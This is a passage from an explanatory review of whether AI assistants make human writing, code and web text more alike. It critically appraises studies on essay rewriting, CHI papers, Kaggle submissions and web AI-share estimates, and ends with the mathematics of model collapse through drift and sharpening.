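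These are early results. Padmakumar and He collected their essays between March and July 2023, and nobody has shown that the effect is the same size with current assistants. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) also criticizes existing studies for covering only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users.

### How much depends on the prompt

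Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, used newer models to compare three prompts for rewriting essays. GPT-5-mini rewrote 1,375 student essays on car-free cities or the US electoral college, once with each prompt. The first prompt asked only for the essay to be improved. The second asked the model to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and connect the paragraphs better. The third told it to rewrite the essay in its own way. GPT-5 then scored every version on several features, and the researchers compared how widely the scores varied before and after rewriting.

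| Change in the variance of scores | Improve | Strengthen the argument | Rewrite freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of perspectives | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

Inoshita and colleagues conclude that homogenisation depends on how people use AI and is not inherent to it. Their figures show that the prompt matters, but they measure how much the essays' scores vary, which is narrower than the title suggests. Under the simplest prompt, the least cohesive third of essays rose from 2.09 to 4.07 on a five-point scale, and the most cohesive third rose from 3.49 to 4.12. The essays became more equally cohesive but not necessarily more alike, since two essays that both score 4 for cohesion can still argue opposite cases.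 Similarly, the greater spread in depth of argument may only mean that the second prompt improved some essays more than others.

Under all three prompts, the average profile of the rewritten essays was closer to that of essays GPT-5-mini wrote from scratch than to that of the originals, which is a stronger sign of convergence. But in this experiment the researchers chose the prompts, and no student decided which changes to keep. Students who reject half the changes would presumably end up with more varied essays.

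In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable test of style. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific texts that people had written before ChatGPT. In most combinations of model, prompt and source, the variance in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%. The one clear exception was when Llama 3 corrected the syntax and grammar of the scientific texts, which raised the variance by 23%.

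The researchers also tested how well classifiers could infer authors' traits, such as age group and political affiliation, from the texts. Accuracy was about 6 points lower on the rewritten versions, and the classifiers more often labelled the authors as older, male or Democrat. The classifiers had been trained on the original texts, and a classifier usually does worse on a style it has not seen, even if the new texts are just as varied. The drop in accuracy may therefore reflect either a loss of personal style or the classifiers' unfamiliarity with the new style.

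### Writing communities before and after ChatGPT

Sourati and colleagues then looked for the same narrowing in published texts. About 778,000 of the study's more than 880,000 texts form three time series: Reddit stories, local news articles from the Patch network, and abstracts of computer science preprints. For each month from January 2018 to late 2024 (late 2023 for the news), the researchers calculated how much the texts varied in linguistic complexity. This variance is high when some authors write plainly and others write long, dense sentences.

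In all three series, the variance began to fall, or fell faster, after ChatGPT's release. Only the news articles showed a significant immediate drop, and that series ends a year after the release. Among the preprints, the variance had already been falling since 2018 and fell faster after the release.

The researchers also tested whether the share of texts that a detector labelled as AI-written predicted later changes in variance. It did for the preprints (with a lag of five months) and Reddit (20 months), but not for the news. This is weak evidence of cause and effect. About 59 of the 83 months in the two longer series came before ChatGPT, when people must have written most of the texts the detector flagged. In those months, the "AI share" probably reflects how predictable human prose was. The Reddit test also estimates the effects of 20 past months from only 83 months of data.

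In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) studied a longer record and concluded, by contrast, that the prose had not become more alike. They analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from all 44 meetings of CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction, between 1982 and 2026. They compared papers from 2021–2023 with those from 2024–2026, the first written after chatbots became widely available. A length-matched measure of vocabulary variety rose by 18.9%, and sentence lengths within papers varied as much as before.

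That conclusion goes too far, because both measures describe variety *within* a paper. If every author adopted the same large vocabulary, each paper would become more varied, but the papers would become more alike. Only one of the study's measures directly tests for shared phrasing. It is the percentage of four-word sequences that occur in at least two of 25 papers from the same year, after all the papers are cut to the same length. This percentage stayed between 0.37% and 0.41% for about a decade, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% in the 2021 to 2025 papers, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. CHI papers therefore did share slightly more phrasing for a few years, but the rise started with papers submitted in September 2020.

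Even this measure was easy to get wrong. In an earlier version, Kosch and colleagues saw a decline in shared phrasing, but the publisher's copyright notice had caused it. The notice appeared in 20 of the 25 papers they sampled for 2020 but in only 6% of papers from 2019.

### Code that looks more alike

Computer code makes it easier to separate wording from ideas, because programmers can implement the same method with different names and commands. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 public submissions from 2019 to mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset.

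The title refers to the random seed, an arbitrary number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Programmers have long favoured 42, the answer to the ultimate question in Douglas Adams's novel. By May 2026, 91.9% of the submissions that set a seed used 42. Burtch writes that the monthly increase in 42's share tripled to 0.92 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. But in the regression, 0.92 is the amount added to the earlier rate of 0.31, so the new rate is about 1.23 points a month, or four times the earlier rate.

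For the rest of the code, Burtch measured the distance between submissions to the same contest in two ways. One compares the literal words and symbols, and the other compares embeddings from an encoder built to find code that does similar things. After ChatGPT's release, the literal distance began to fall by 0.0017 a month from about 0.78. The embedding distance had been rising by about 0.0005 a month and then fell by about 0.0002 a month, but this change was not statistically significant.

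The margin of error for the second result includes a downturn as large as the one in wording, so that result alone doesn't show that approaches stayed varied. The effective rank of each contest's submissions gives better evidence. For wording, the monthly trend in effective rank dropped by 0.160, from a rise of 0.050 to a fall of 0.110. For approach, the estimated change in trend was slightly positive, and the bottom of the margin of error was only −0.019.

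The convergence was strongest in variable names and in routine steps such as loading data and drawing plots. It was weakest among the most distinctive submissions, and it did not extend to the commands that choose a machine-learning algorithm. However, in contests where more submissions had comments that looked AI-written, approaches were also slightly more similar, though the effect was about half as large as for wording.

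Kaggle may encourage varied ideas more than most settings do, since contestants gain from finding something their rivals have missed. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues found the reverse pattern in US college applicants' personal statements, where words became more varied and ideas less varied after ChatGPT's release. Neither result is enough to conclude that AI affects only wording or only ideas.

### New topics, new authors and older trends

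A community's writing can change for reasons other than AI use, most obviously a change of subject. CHI, for example, now publishes far more work on AI than it used to. Kosch and colleagues therefore trained a classifier only on function words, such as "of", "across" and "while", which depend little on the topic. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.864 at distinguishing papers from before 2024 from later ones, but only 0.581 when the dividing year was 2014. This shows that style changed, but not that it became more uniform. The rise in shared four-word phrases also remained when the researchers removed phrases containing AI vocabulary. Burtch avoids most of the problem by comparing only submissions to the same contest.

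New authors are a more serious problem because they may write differently with or without AI, and CHI grew from 637 papers in 2022 to 1,703 in 2026. Kosch and colleagues mention same-author controls, but acknowledge in their limitations that they did not compare the same authors over time. Burtch made this comparison for contestants who had taken part before ChatGPT. The wording of their code also moved closer to their competitors', by 0.032, while the distance in approach changed by only 0.002.

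A field's style could also change if more of its authors write English as a second language, and the CHI study does not separate these authors from native speakers. Their use of AI makes it harder to say what counts as a loss. If an assistant corrects grammar and fixes awkward sentences, papers may vary less in complexity because they contain fewer mistakes, a change that many authors and readers would welcome.

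Trends older than ChatGPT account for part of the change in several cases. Words in CHI papers began to get longer in about 2021, when the conference also replaced its page limit with a word limit. The random seed 42 was already becoming more common, and preprint abstracts were already becoming more uniform. In these cases AI can at most have accelerated the change. In Kaggle code, however, the average difference in wording between submissions had been flat before ChatGPT. Because the Kaggle data also compare the same contestants on the same tasks, they are the best field evidence that AI tools make people's work more alike.

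### How conformity could spread

The experiments and the Kaggle study point to two direct ways that AI makes people's work more alike, which are that many people receive the same suggestion and many leave the same choices to the assistant. Burtch argues that programmers tell the assistant what they care about, such as the algorithm, and accept its defaults for everything else. This would explain why seeds and variable names converge while methods don't. It also implies that ideas will converge wherever people leave them to the model. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review, argues that this is a real possibility because assistants now help people reason and justify their views as well as phrase them.

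People may also imitate the AI text they read. Kosch and colleagues cite work by Yakura and others, who found that words typical of ChatGPT had become more common in unscripted academic speech on podcasts. Such increases can reverse. In CHI papers, the word "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. Newer models may have stopped using it, or authors may have learned to avoid it.

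Finally, reviewers and employers may reward polished, conventional prose. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, put this pressure into a mathematical model. Each writer has a preferred style, which the model represents as a set of frequencies for different words and constructions. At every step the writer's current style moves part of the way towards a target:

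target = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × assistant's style

Here λ is the writer's conformity, from 0 (ignores the assistant) to 1 (copies it fully). If λ stays fixed, the writer's style settles at the target. If two writers have the same λ and use the same assistant, every difference between their styles shrinks to (1 − λ) of its original size and stays there.

Suppose writer A naturally chooses "but" over "however" 90% of the time and writer B does so 30% of the time, and both have a λ of 0.5. The table shows how often each ends up choosing "but" with different kinds of assistant.

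| Assistant | Writer A uses "but" | Writer B uses "but" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| Shared, always uses "but" 20% of the time | 55% | 25% | 30 points |
| Shared, learns from both writers | 75% | 45% | 30 points |
| Personal, learns half from its user and half from both | 80% | 40% | 40 points |

When all writers conform equally, an assistant that learns from their writing changes the style they converge on but doesn't make their writing any more alike than a fixed assistant does. But when Thejaswi and colleagues simulated writers with different levels of conformity, an assistant that learned from all of them led to lower final diversity than a fixed one. Personalised assistants preserved more variety.

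The remaining difference depends on the assumption that people's preferences never change. If writers come to prefer what they read, as the podcast evidence suggests they might, their preferred styles would converge too and the loss could continue.

Thejaswi and colleagues also let writers choose how much to conform. Let b be the reward for polish, c the cost of abandoning one's own style, and θ the value of standing out. If all writers have the same values and b is greater than 2θ, then

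λ each writer chooses = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

λ that is best for the group = (b − 2θ) / (b − 2θ + c)

The extra θ appears because one writer's distinctive style also helps the others stand out, a benefit the writer has no reason to consider. With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, each writer chooses a λ of 0.67, although 0.5 would be better for everyone. This is a formal version of Doshi and Hauser's social dilemma. If θ is zero, the two values are equal and conformity is useful standardisation. The researchers tested the model only in simulations and have yet to measure how much real writers and readers value distinctiveness.

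## How much of the web is written by AI, and has it become less varied?

By August 2026, about a quarter of the web pages that a crawler could reach contained text that AI had written or edited. The share among newly published pages is higher, probably between a third and a half. The evidence that the web has become less varied is much weaker. One study found that pages became slightly more alike in meaning as AI text spread, but it could not show that AI was the cause.

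### All pages and new pages

Published estimates run from 10% to 50% or more, largely because researchers count different things. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest count, based on 5.1 million pages of any age and language sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers use to train language models. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses English pages from the same archive and gives one figure for all of them and another for those dated after ChatGPT's release.

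*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers only pages that the Internet Archive had just saved for the first time, with at most one from each site. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite (May 2026), covers only new English articles. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) classifies whole sites, and counts a site as AI-written only if AI wrote most of its prose.

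| Study | What it counts | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, any language | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All English-only pages | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| He and colleagues | English sites with mostly AI-written prose | January–July 2026 | 21% |
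| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, one per site | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, mainly AI-written | Early 2026 | 50% |

The share among all pages is lower than the share among new ones because many pages are older than ChatGPT. If a fraction n of pages is new, and AI wrote or edited a share f of those, then

AI share of all pages = n × f

The Pew Research Center's figures of 10% and 35% are consistent if about 29% of English pages date from after ChatGPT's release. That share is a rough guide because, according to Pew's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages are not a random subset.

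Graphite reports a plateau and Visokay and colleagues report acceleration partly because Graphite measures new articles and Visokay and colleagues measure all pages. In Graphite's data, AI's share of new articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI's share of all pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. If a quarter of all pages turned over each year and AI wrote half of the replacements, a share of 10% would rise to 20% after one year and 27.5% after two, even though the mix of new pages stayed the same.

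But growth slows in that example, so a plateau can't produce lasting acceleration. Some of the measured acceleration occurs because the earlier period includes months when AI still wrote few new pages. The rest may come from faster turnover or from non-article pages, such as those of shops and small businesses.

AI text is much more common on less central websites. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, which scores a site higher when many well-linked sites link to it. The share of AI text was 11.6% in the most central tier, which includes Mozilla and the European Union, and 27.5% in the least central, which includes local businesses and personal sites. The two least central tiers hold 71% of pages and account for 79% of the growth in AI text since December 2021. On .edu and .gov sites, the share was only about 6%.

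People who mostly read well-known sites will therefore see less AI text than the overall figure suggests, though search engines can still lead them to it. He and colleagues searched Bing for 10,000 how-to questions, and for about two-thirds of them the top 20 results included at least one site with mostly AI-written prose. Graphite reports that AI-written articles mostly do not appear in Google, so exposure may depend on the search engine.

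### Detector errors, language and sampling

None of these researchers knew who had written the pages. They used detectors, programs that judge from the wording whether AI wrote a text. A detector misses some AI text and wrongly flags some human text, so

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

where sensitivity is the proportion of AI texts that the detector catches. Solving for the true share gives

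true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Bestvater and colleagues did not make this correction. Their detector, Open Pangram, flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and Visokay and colleagues found that it caught 72% of the AI texts in a standard English test set. With these rates, Pew's 10% becomes (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.72 − 0.01), or about 13%. The two teams set the detector's threshold differently, so the true correction may be somewhat larger or smaller. The corrected figure is still far below the 33% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages.

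Most of the remaining gap seems to come from which text each study analyzed. Visokay and colleagues extracted each page's main text and dropped pages where it was under 500 characters, which removed about 42% of the captures. Pew used the full body text of every page, including short pages, where AI text is rarer. Visokay and colleagues calculate that Open Pangram would flag 13% to 19% of English pages if they also kept everything. Pew's 10% is below that range, so part of the difference remains unexplained, although they write that the range "brackets" Pew's figure.

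The larger study's correction also depends on assumptions. Visokay and colleagues measured false positives on pages from before 2022 and let the detectors' accuracy change once after that. Fifteen versions of this model put the August 2026 share between 22% and 24%. When a small pilot let the false-positive rate drift gradually instead, the estimates ranged from 9% to 22%, with a decline towards the end. A rise in flagged pages can mean more AI text or more false alarms, and the data alone can't separate the two. The main model also finds AI text on up to 4.9% of pages in one tier in 2019, when there was hardly any, so it probably still counts some human writing as AI. The stated margin of 22.9% to 24.4% is therefore too narrow, and the acceleration is less certain than the rise.

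Pew and Dolezal and colleagues both arrived at 35%, but they used detectors from the same company, Pangram, so their results aren't fully independent. He and colleagues used Binoculars, a different kind of detector that measures how predictable a text is. It performs badly on ordinary web pages, flagging only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in recent snapshots. He and colleagues compensate by combining its scores for 15 pages per site. In their tests, this method misclassified 0.12% of human-written sites and missed about 2% of AI-written ones. They still treat their 21% as a lower bound because Binoculars misses text from the newest models.

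Visokay and colleagues estimate that 17% of pages without any English contain AI text, about half the share for English-only pages. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain because Open Pangram detected only 36% of the AI texts in their non-English test set.

Sampling explains some of the higher figures. Dolezal and colleagues took one page per site, so a plumber's website counted as much as a national newspaper's, and AI text is more common on small sites. Graphite counted only articles, which also raises its figure because articles tend to be longer, and Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 30% of long pages but only 15% of short ones. The figures also depend on what counts as AI-written. Axios, in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), cautioned that many articles now mix human and AI writing. A widely quoted figure from the company Ahrefs, 74% of new pages, counts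 pages containing any AI-generated material.

### Are pages becoming more alike in meaning?

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether variety fell as AI text spread. For each of 33 months between August 2022 and May 2025, they calculated the mean cosine similarity between new pages and compared it with AI's share of those pages. The two rose together, with a correlation of 0.47 (p = 0.004). Over the whole period, mean similarity was 33% higher among pages with AI text (0.0701) than among the others (0.0526).

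A correlation between two series that both trend upwards is weak evidence that one causes the other. AI's share of new pages rose through most of the period, so anything else that rose would also correlate with it. For example, people probably published more pages *about* AI in those years, and pages on the same topic have similar embeddings whoever writes them. Neighbouring months also tend to resemble each other, so 33 months carry less information than 33 independent observations, and the p-value overstates the evidence. A better test would remove both trends and check whether similarity jumped in the months when AI's share jumped, but Dolezal and colleagues do not report one.

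The comparison between AI pages and other pages does not depend on the trend, but the two groups may cover different subjects. He and colleagues found that sites with mostly AI-written prose more often sell goods and services and are less often personal. Subject matters because two advertisements for roof repairs will be similar even if different people wrote them. Dolezal and colleagues did not match the texts by length either, and Liu and Shu showed with other data that differences in length alone can create differences in similarity.

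Even if AI caused the whole difference, its effect on the web would be modest so far. With AI text on 35% of pages, only about 12% of random pairs consist of two AI pages. If mixed pairs are no more alike than two human pages, mean similarity across all pairs rises 4%, from 0.0526 to 0.0547. If the similarity of mixed pairs is halfway between that of human pairs and AI pairs, the mean rises 12%, to 0.0587. In either case, random web pages would still have very little in common.

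### Style and stock phrases

Dolezal and colleagues measured style similarity by comparing the three-character strings in the first 2,000 characters of each page. For each pair of pages, they divided the number of shared strings by the number of distinct strings across both pages. *River* (riv, ive, ver) and *liver* (liv, ive, ver) share two of four strings, so they score 0.5. Style similarity had a correlation of 0.24 with AI's share, which was not significant (p = 0.17). In the team's survey, 83% of US adults leaned towards agreeing that individual writing styles are giving way to a uniform voice.

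This null result doesn't show that the public is wrong. With 33 months of data, a correlation must reach about 0.34 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test would often miss a weaker link. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.11 to 0.54, even assuming the months are independent. It includes 0.47, the correlation for meaning, so the study can't show that meaning converged more than style. The measure is also a poor guide to style. It records only whether a string occurs, so a page with twenty em dashes can score the same as a page with one, and it largely ignores sentence length and rhythm.

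Bestvater and colleagues counted some of these features directly on pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Their "AI vocabulary" list has 27 words and phrases, such as "delve", "tapestry" and "pivotal".

| Uses per 10,000 words | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | Late 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dash | 5.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Comma before the last item in a list | 34.0 | 42.6 | 51.1 | 55.5 |
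| AI vocabulary | 11.9 | 21.4 | 28.2 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

Bestvater and colleagues report that AI vocabulary has more than doubled since 2023, which is true if measured from early 2023. That starting figure must come from relatively few pages, because ChatGPT was only months old and most pages have no date. From late 2023, AI vocabulary rose by only 21%, while em dashes became 2.7 times as common. AI vocabulary and the "not just" construction became slightly rarer in 2026, much as "delve" did in the conference papers that Kosch and colleagues studied.

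These counts show that the average style of new pages has moved towards that of chatbots, but they don't measure how much pages differ from one another. If half of all sites adopted the em dash and the other half avoided it, average em dash use would rise, but sites would differ more in style than before.

### A forecast based on Wikipedia

Satharasi and Iyengar (2025), in *Future of AI Models*, claim that English Wikipedia became less varied between 2013 and 2025. They took pages from Common Crawl for each year and found that the mean cosine similarity between them rose over the period. They attribute the rise largely to AI-generated text, and predict that AI models will collapse after 2035.

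The data do not support that explanation. Satharasi and Iyengar didn't use an AI detector, so they can't tell whether AI wrote any of the pages. Similarity was already rising in 2013, and they report a marked increase from 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They don't report how many pages they had for each year. They also selected pages with a .com address, but Wikipedia is on a .org site, so it is unclear what they sampled. Their encoder belongs to the BGE family, and in Liu and Shu's test, a BGE encoder's similarity scores rose by 0.16 with longer versions of the same texts. The increase in the Wikipedia data is less than half that, so longer articles alone might explain it.

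The date of 2035 comes from a curve that the researchers chose in advance:

similarity = 0.35 + 0.0935 × (1 − e^(−0.1029 × (year − 2013)))

A curve of this form rises quickly at first and then levels off, whatever happens on the web. On the fitted curve, similarity rose by 0.025 between 2013 and 2016 but only by 0.010 between 2022 and 2025, so the curve shows no acceleration after ChatGPT's release. The predicted collapse is the point where the curve has completed 90% of its total rise, when mean similarity would be 0.43, compared with 0.42 in 2025.

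## Why can training on model output remove variety at each generation?

Models will keep losing variety only if something removes it in every generation, that is, each time developers train a new model on an older one's output. Researchers have analysed two such mechanisms in detail, drift and sharpening. Drift is the random loss of rare items, which happens because each generation learns from a finite sample. Sharpening is the systematic over-production of what is already common. Both lower diversity scores, but collecting more text helps only against drift.

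The simplest calculations assume replacement, where developers discard all earlier data and train each model only on the latest model's output. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a worst case that is unlikely in practice. Still, each mechanism is easiest to see in this setting because there is no human text to slow or stop the loss.

### Three sources of error

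The best-known account of model collapse, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, Nature, 2024), distinguishes two stages. In early collapse, a model starts to lose information about the tail of the original distribution. In late collapse, its output has little resemblance to the original data and often much less variance. For example, a model in early collapse might never compare time to a sandwich but still compare it to a river or a thief about as often as people do, while a model in late collapse might compare it only to a river.

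Shumailov and colleagues name three errors that can build up over generations. Statistical approximation error, which they consider the main one, arises because every training set is finite, and it would vanish with unlimited data. Functional expressivity error arises because a model has limited capacity. Suppose a website has only very short and very long reviews, and a model can represent review length only as a single bell curve. The curve will centre on medium-length reviews, which nobody wrote. More data doesn't help, but without other errors this damage occurs only once, because the model's output follows a single bell curve, which the next model can fit perfectly. Functional approximation error comes from limitations of the training procedure, such as a poorly chosen objective or the biases of the optimisation method.

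These three errors can compound or partly cancel. A more powerful model may recover the true distribution better, or it may fit the noise in its sample more closely. The theory assumes that each new dataset comes from the fitted model's unaltered probabilities, so the three errors don't include the effects of sampling settings such as temperature. Sharpening the probabilities with these settings needs a separate analysis.

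### Drift

The simplest possible language model just counts. It reads n words and gives each one a probability equal to its share of the total. The next model does the same with n words drawn from the first. If a word has share p, then

probability that the word is missing from n draws = (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance that the word is missing from the sample is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, even though it should appear once on average. If it is missing, the new model gives it a probability of zero, and it cannot reappear in later generations. Repeating the calculation for each generation gives a 73% chance that the word has disappeared after five generations and 84% after ten.

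*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) shows that a word's expected share stays the same from one generation to the next, so the process isn't biased against rare words. In the example, the word vanishes in 37% of cases, but its average share rises to about 0.0016 in the other 63%, which balances the loss. The process can still remove variety because a word whose share rises can fall again later, and any word that reaches zero stays there.

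Population genetics has long used the same mathematics. Its Wright–Fisher model describes how gene variants spread or vanish by chance in a finite population. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) treats the words of a vocabulary as the variants, one of which eventually replaces all the others. An earlier paper, *Structural Drift*, applied the idea to chains of learners who pass on a message, as in the game of Telephone.

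Drift also lowers Simpson diversity, D (the chance that two random draws from a model differ), at a predictable rate. Consider two draws from a new model that has simply counted its n training words. With probability 1/n, both draws point to the same training word and must match. Otherwise they point to two separate words from the old model's output, which differ with the old probability. So on average

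D after one generation = (1 − 1/n) × D before

D after t generations = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ × starting D

After 100 generations, about 37% of the original diversity remains if n = 100, and about 90% remains if n = 1,000. Gilestro (2026) checked this formula against a simulation in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* and found that the two agreed to within 0.5%.

Simpson diversity depends mainly on common items, so it is poor at detecting early collapse. With n = 1,000, it falls by only 1% over ten generations, while a word that starts with a share of 0.001 has an 84% chance of disappearing.

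Seddik and colleagues extended the analysis to models that predict the next token from the preceding ones. In their model, training amounts to counting which tokens follow each context, such as "Time is a". The size of the corpus then matters less than the number of times the context occurs. A corpus of trillions of words can contain only a hundred examples of how a particular phrase continues, and for that phrase n is 100.

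Researchers have proved that under replacement, each context ends in what they call total collapse, where one continuation has a probability of 1. This is expected to take at least on the order of n generations and at most on the order of n². In the first section's example, with five continuations of "Time is a" and n = 100, the bounds are 83 and about 6,500 generations. Their simulations suggest that the time grows roughly in proportion to n, so the lower bound is the better guide.

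A continuation's chance of being the one that survives equals its original share, so *river* would survive half the time and *sandwich* 4% of the time. If many companies trained separate chains of models and only drift acted on them, the chains would settle on different words. Each model would lose its variety, but their pooled output would on average keep the original proportions. Drift alone therefore can't explain why models from unrelated companies all produce *river*. Their agreement suggests shared training data or shared preferences.

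### Why an unbiased estimate of variance still shrinks

Some properties of text, such as sentence length, are quantities. Shumailov and colleagues analysed this case with a normal distribution (a bell curve). Each generation draws n values from the previous curve, estimates their mean and variance, and uses the estimates for the next curve. The variance estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, but they proved that the variance still tends to zero over successive generations with probability 1.

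The explanation is that the errors multiply:

new variance = old variance × F

where F is a random factor with an average of 1. Suppose, to keep it simple, that F is either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. One increase and one decrease leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original variance, and ten of each leave less than 6%. The average over many chains remains at 1 only because a few lucky chains reach enormous values. Twenty increases in a row, for instance, would multiply the variance by more than 3,000.

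For real samples from a normal distribution, the average of ln F is about −1/(n − 1). With n = 100, the variance in a typical chain falls by about 1% per generation, to roughly 36% of its starting value after 100 generations. This is close to the figure for Simpson diversity.

Shumailov and colleagues also proved that the expected squared distance between the original distribution and the latest curve grows without limit. Rare chains whose variance has become very large dominate that expectation. In almost every chain, the mean eventually stops moving, because each step is proportional to a spread that is shrinking. A typical chain would end with sentences of nearly identical length, somewhat longer or shorter than the original average.

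In *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Ott (2025) proved almost-sure versions of such results and showed that collapse occurs unless the amount of data grows fast enough or earlier data stays in use. The formula for Simpson diversity gives an idea of how fast is enough. If n starts at 100 and doubles every generation, the total loss never exceeds about 2%. If n instead increases by only 100 each generation, the loss eventually approaches 100%. Collapse is then mathematically certain but can be too slow to matter, since the loss takes about 1,000 generations to reach 7%.

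### Sharpening

Sharpening needs no sampling error at all. Suppose developers sample from a model at temperature 0.9, collect unlimited output, and train a new model that reproduces it perfectly. Each generation then raises every probability to the power 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For two options,

odds after k generations = (starting odds)^(1.11ᵏ)

A 60/40 split has odds of 1.5. After one generation it is 61/39, a change few people would notice. After 10 generations it is about 76/24, and after 20 it is 97/3. The change is slow at first because the exponent on the original odds grows by 11% each generation.

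Ten such generations have the same effect as sampling once from the original model at a temperature of 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. In the "Time is a" example, *river* rises from 50% to 85% and *sandwich* falls from 4% to 0.06%. After 20 generations, *river* reaches 99.7%. Unlike drift, sharpening has a predictable outcome, because the probability of whichever word was most common at the start approaches 100%. Separate chains with the same starting point would therefore all converge on the same word.

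The table shows the average Simpson diversity of two options that start at 60/40.

| Samples per generation | Temperature | Start | After 10 generations | After 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Unlimited | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.07 |

A hundred times more data practically eliminates drift over this period. Riis proves the general result for models that predict from several preceding words, showing that sampling noise vanishes as the corpus becomes infinite and that any distribution such a model can reproduce consistently stays the same. With sharpening, variety still declines, and larger samples only make each generation follow that decline more closely.

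With top-p sampling at p = 0.9, by contrast, the first generation keeps only *river*, *thief* and *weaver*, as in the first section. The second generation removes nothing, because *river* (56%) and *thief* (28%) together fall short of 90%, so *weaver* is still needed. With unlimited data, the losses stop once every remaining option has a share above 10%, which means at most nine options can survive in any context. That limit would drastically reduce the variety of surnames, though it might be tolerable for metaphors.

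Preference tuning can also sharpen a model's output distribution. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters' taste for typical text raises probabilities to a power γ. If so, and if developers repeat the same tuning in each generation, γ replaces 1.11 in the formula. Filters that keep the most predictable text have a similar effect. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) compares these filters to conformist learning in human cultures, where people copy common behaviour more often than its frequency alone would predict.

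Sampling at temperature 1 without a filter causes no sharpening, and a temperature above 1 reverses it. At 1.1, the 60/40 split would move to about 54/46 after ten generations. But a higher temperature also makes errors more common, and each new model learns them as if they were ordinary text.

The two mechanisms usually occur together. Shumailov and colleagues generated their synthetic text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing at random. Their language-model experiments therefore don't isolate sampling error, which they treat as primary in their theory.

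### Chains of learners and their shared prior

Counting models have no built-in biases, but real learners find some things easier to pick up than others. Linguists study the long-term effects of this as iterated learning, in which each learner acquires a behaviour by observing someone who acquired it the same way. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) reviews twenty years of this work. A central idea is the bottleneck. No child hears every possible sentence, so a form survives only if learners can reconstruct it from a limited sample. A learner who has never heard "strolled" can work it out from "stroll", but has to hear "strode" to learn it.

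Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved where such a chain ends up. Their learners combine evidence with a prior according to Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h)

Here h is a possible language, d is the data a learner observes, and the prior P(h) is the probability the learner gives that language before seeing any data. Each learner picks a language at random according to the posterior, P(h | d), and uses it to produce data for the next learner.

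Suppose the probability that a learner speaks each language matches the prior. The data this learner produces then follow the distribution that the next learner's prior predicts, so if the next learner draws a language from its posterior, the probability of each language again matches the prior. As long as a chain of learners can get from any language to any other, the distribution of languages converges to the prior, whatever the first learner heard.

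The original data can quickly lose their influence. In a small example with two languages, A and B, each learner has a 60% prior for A and hears one word, which points to the wrong language 5% of the time. If the chain starts with a speaker of B, the first learner has a 12% chance of adopting A, the fifth 40% and the tenth 53%. The chance levels off at 60%, the same as the prior.

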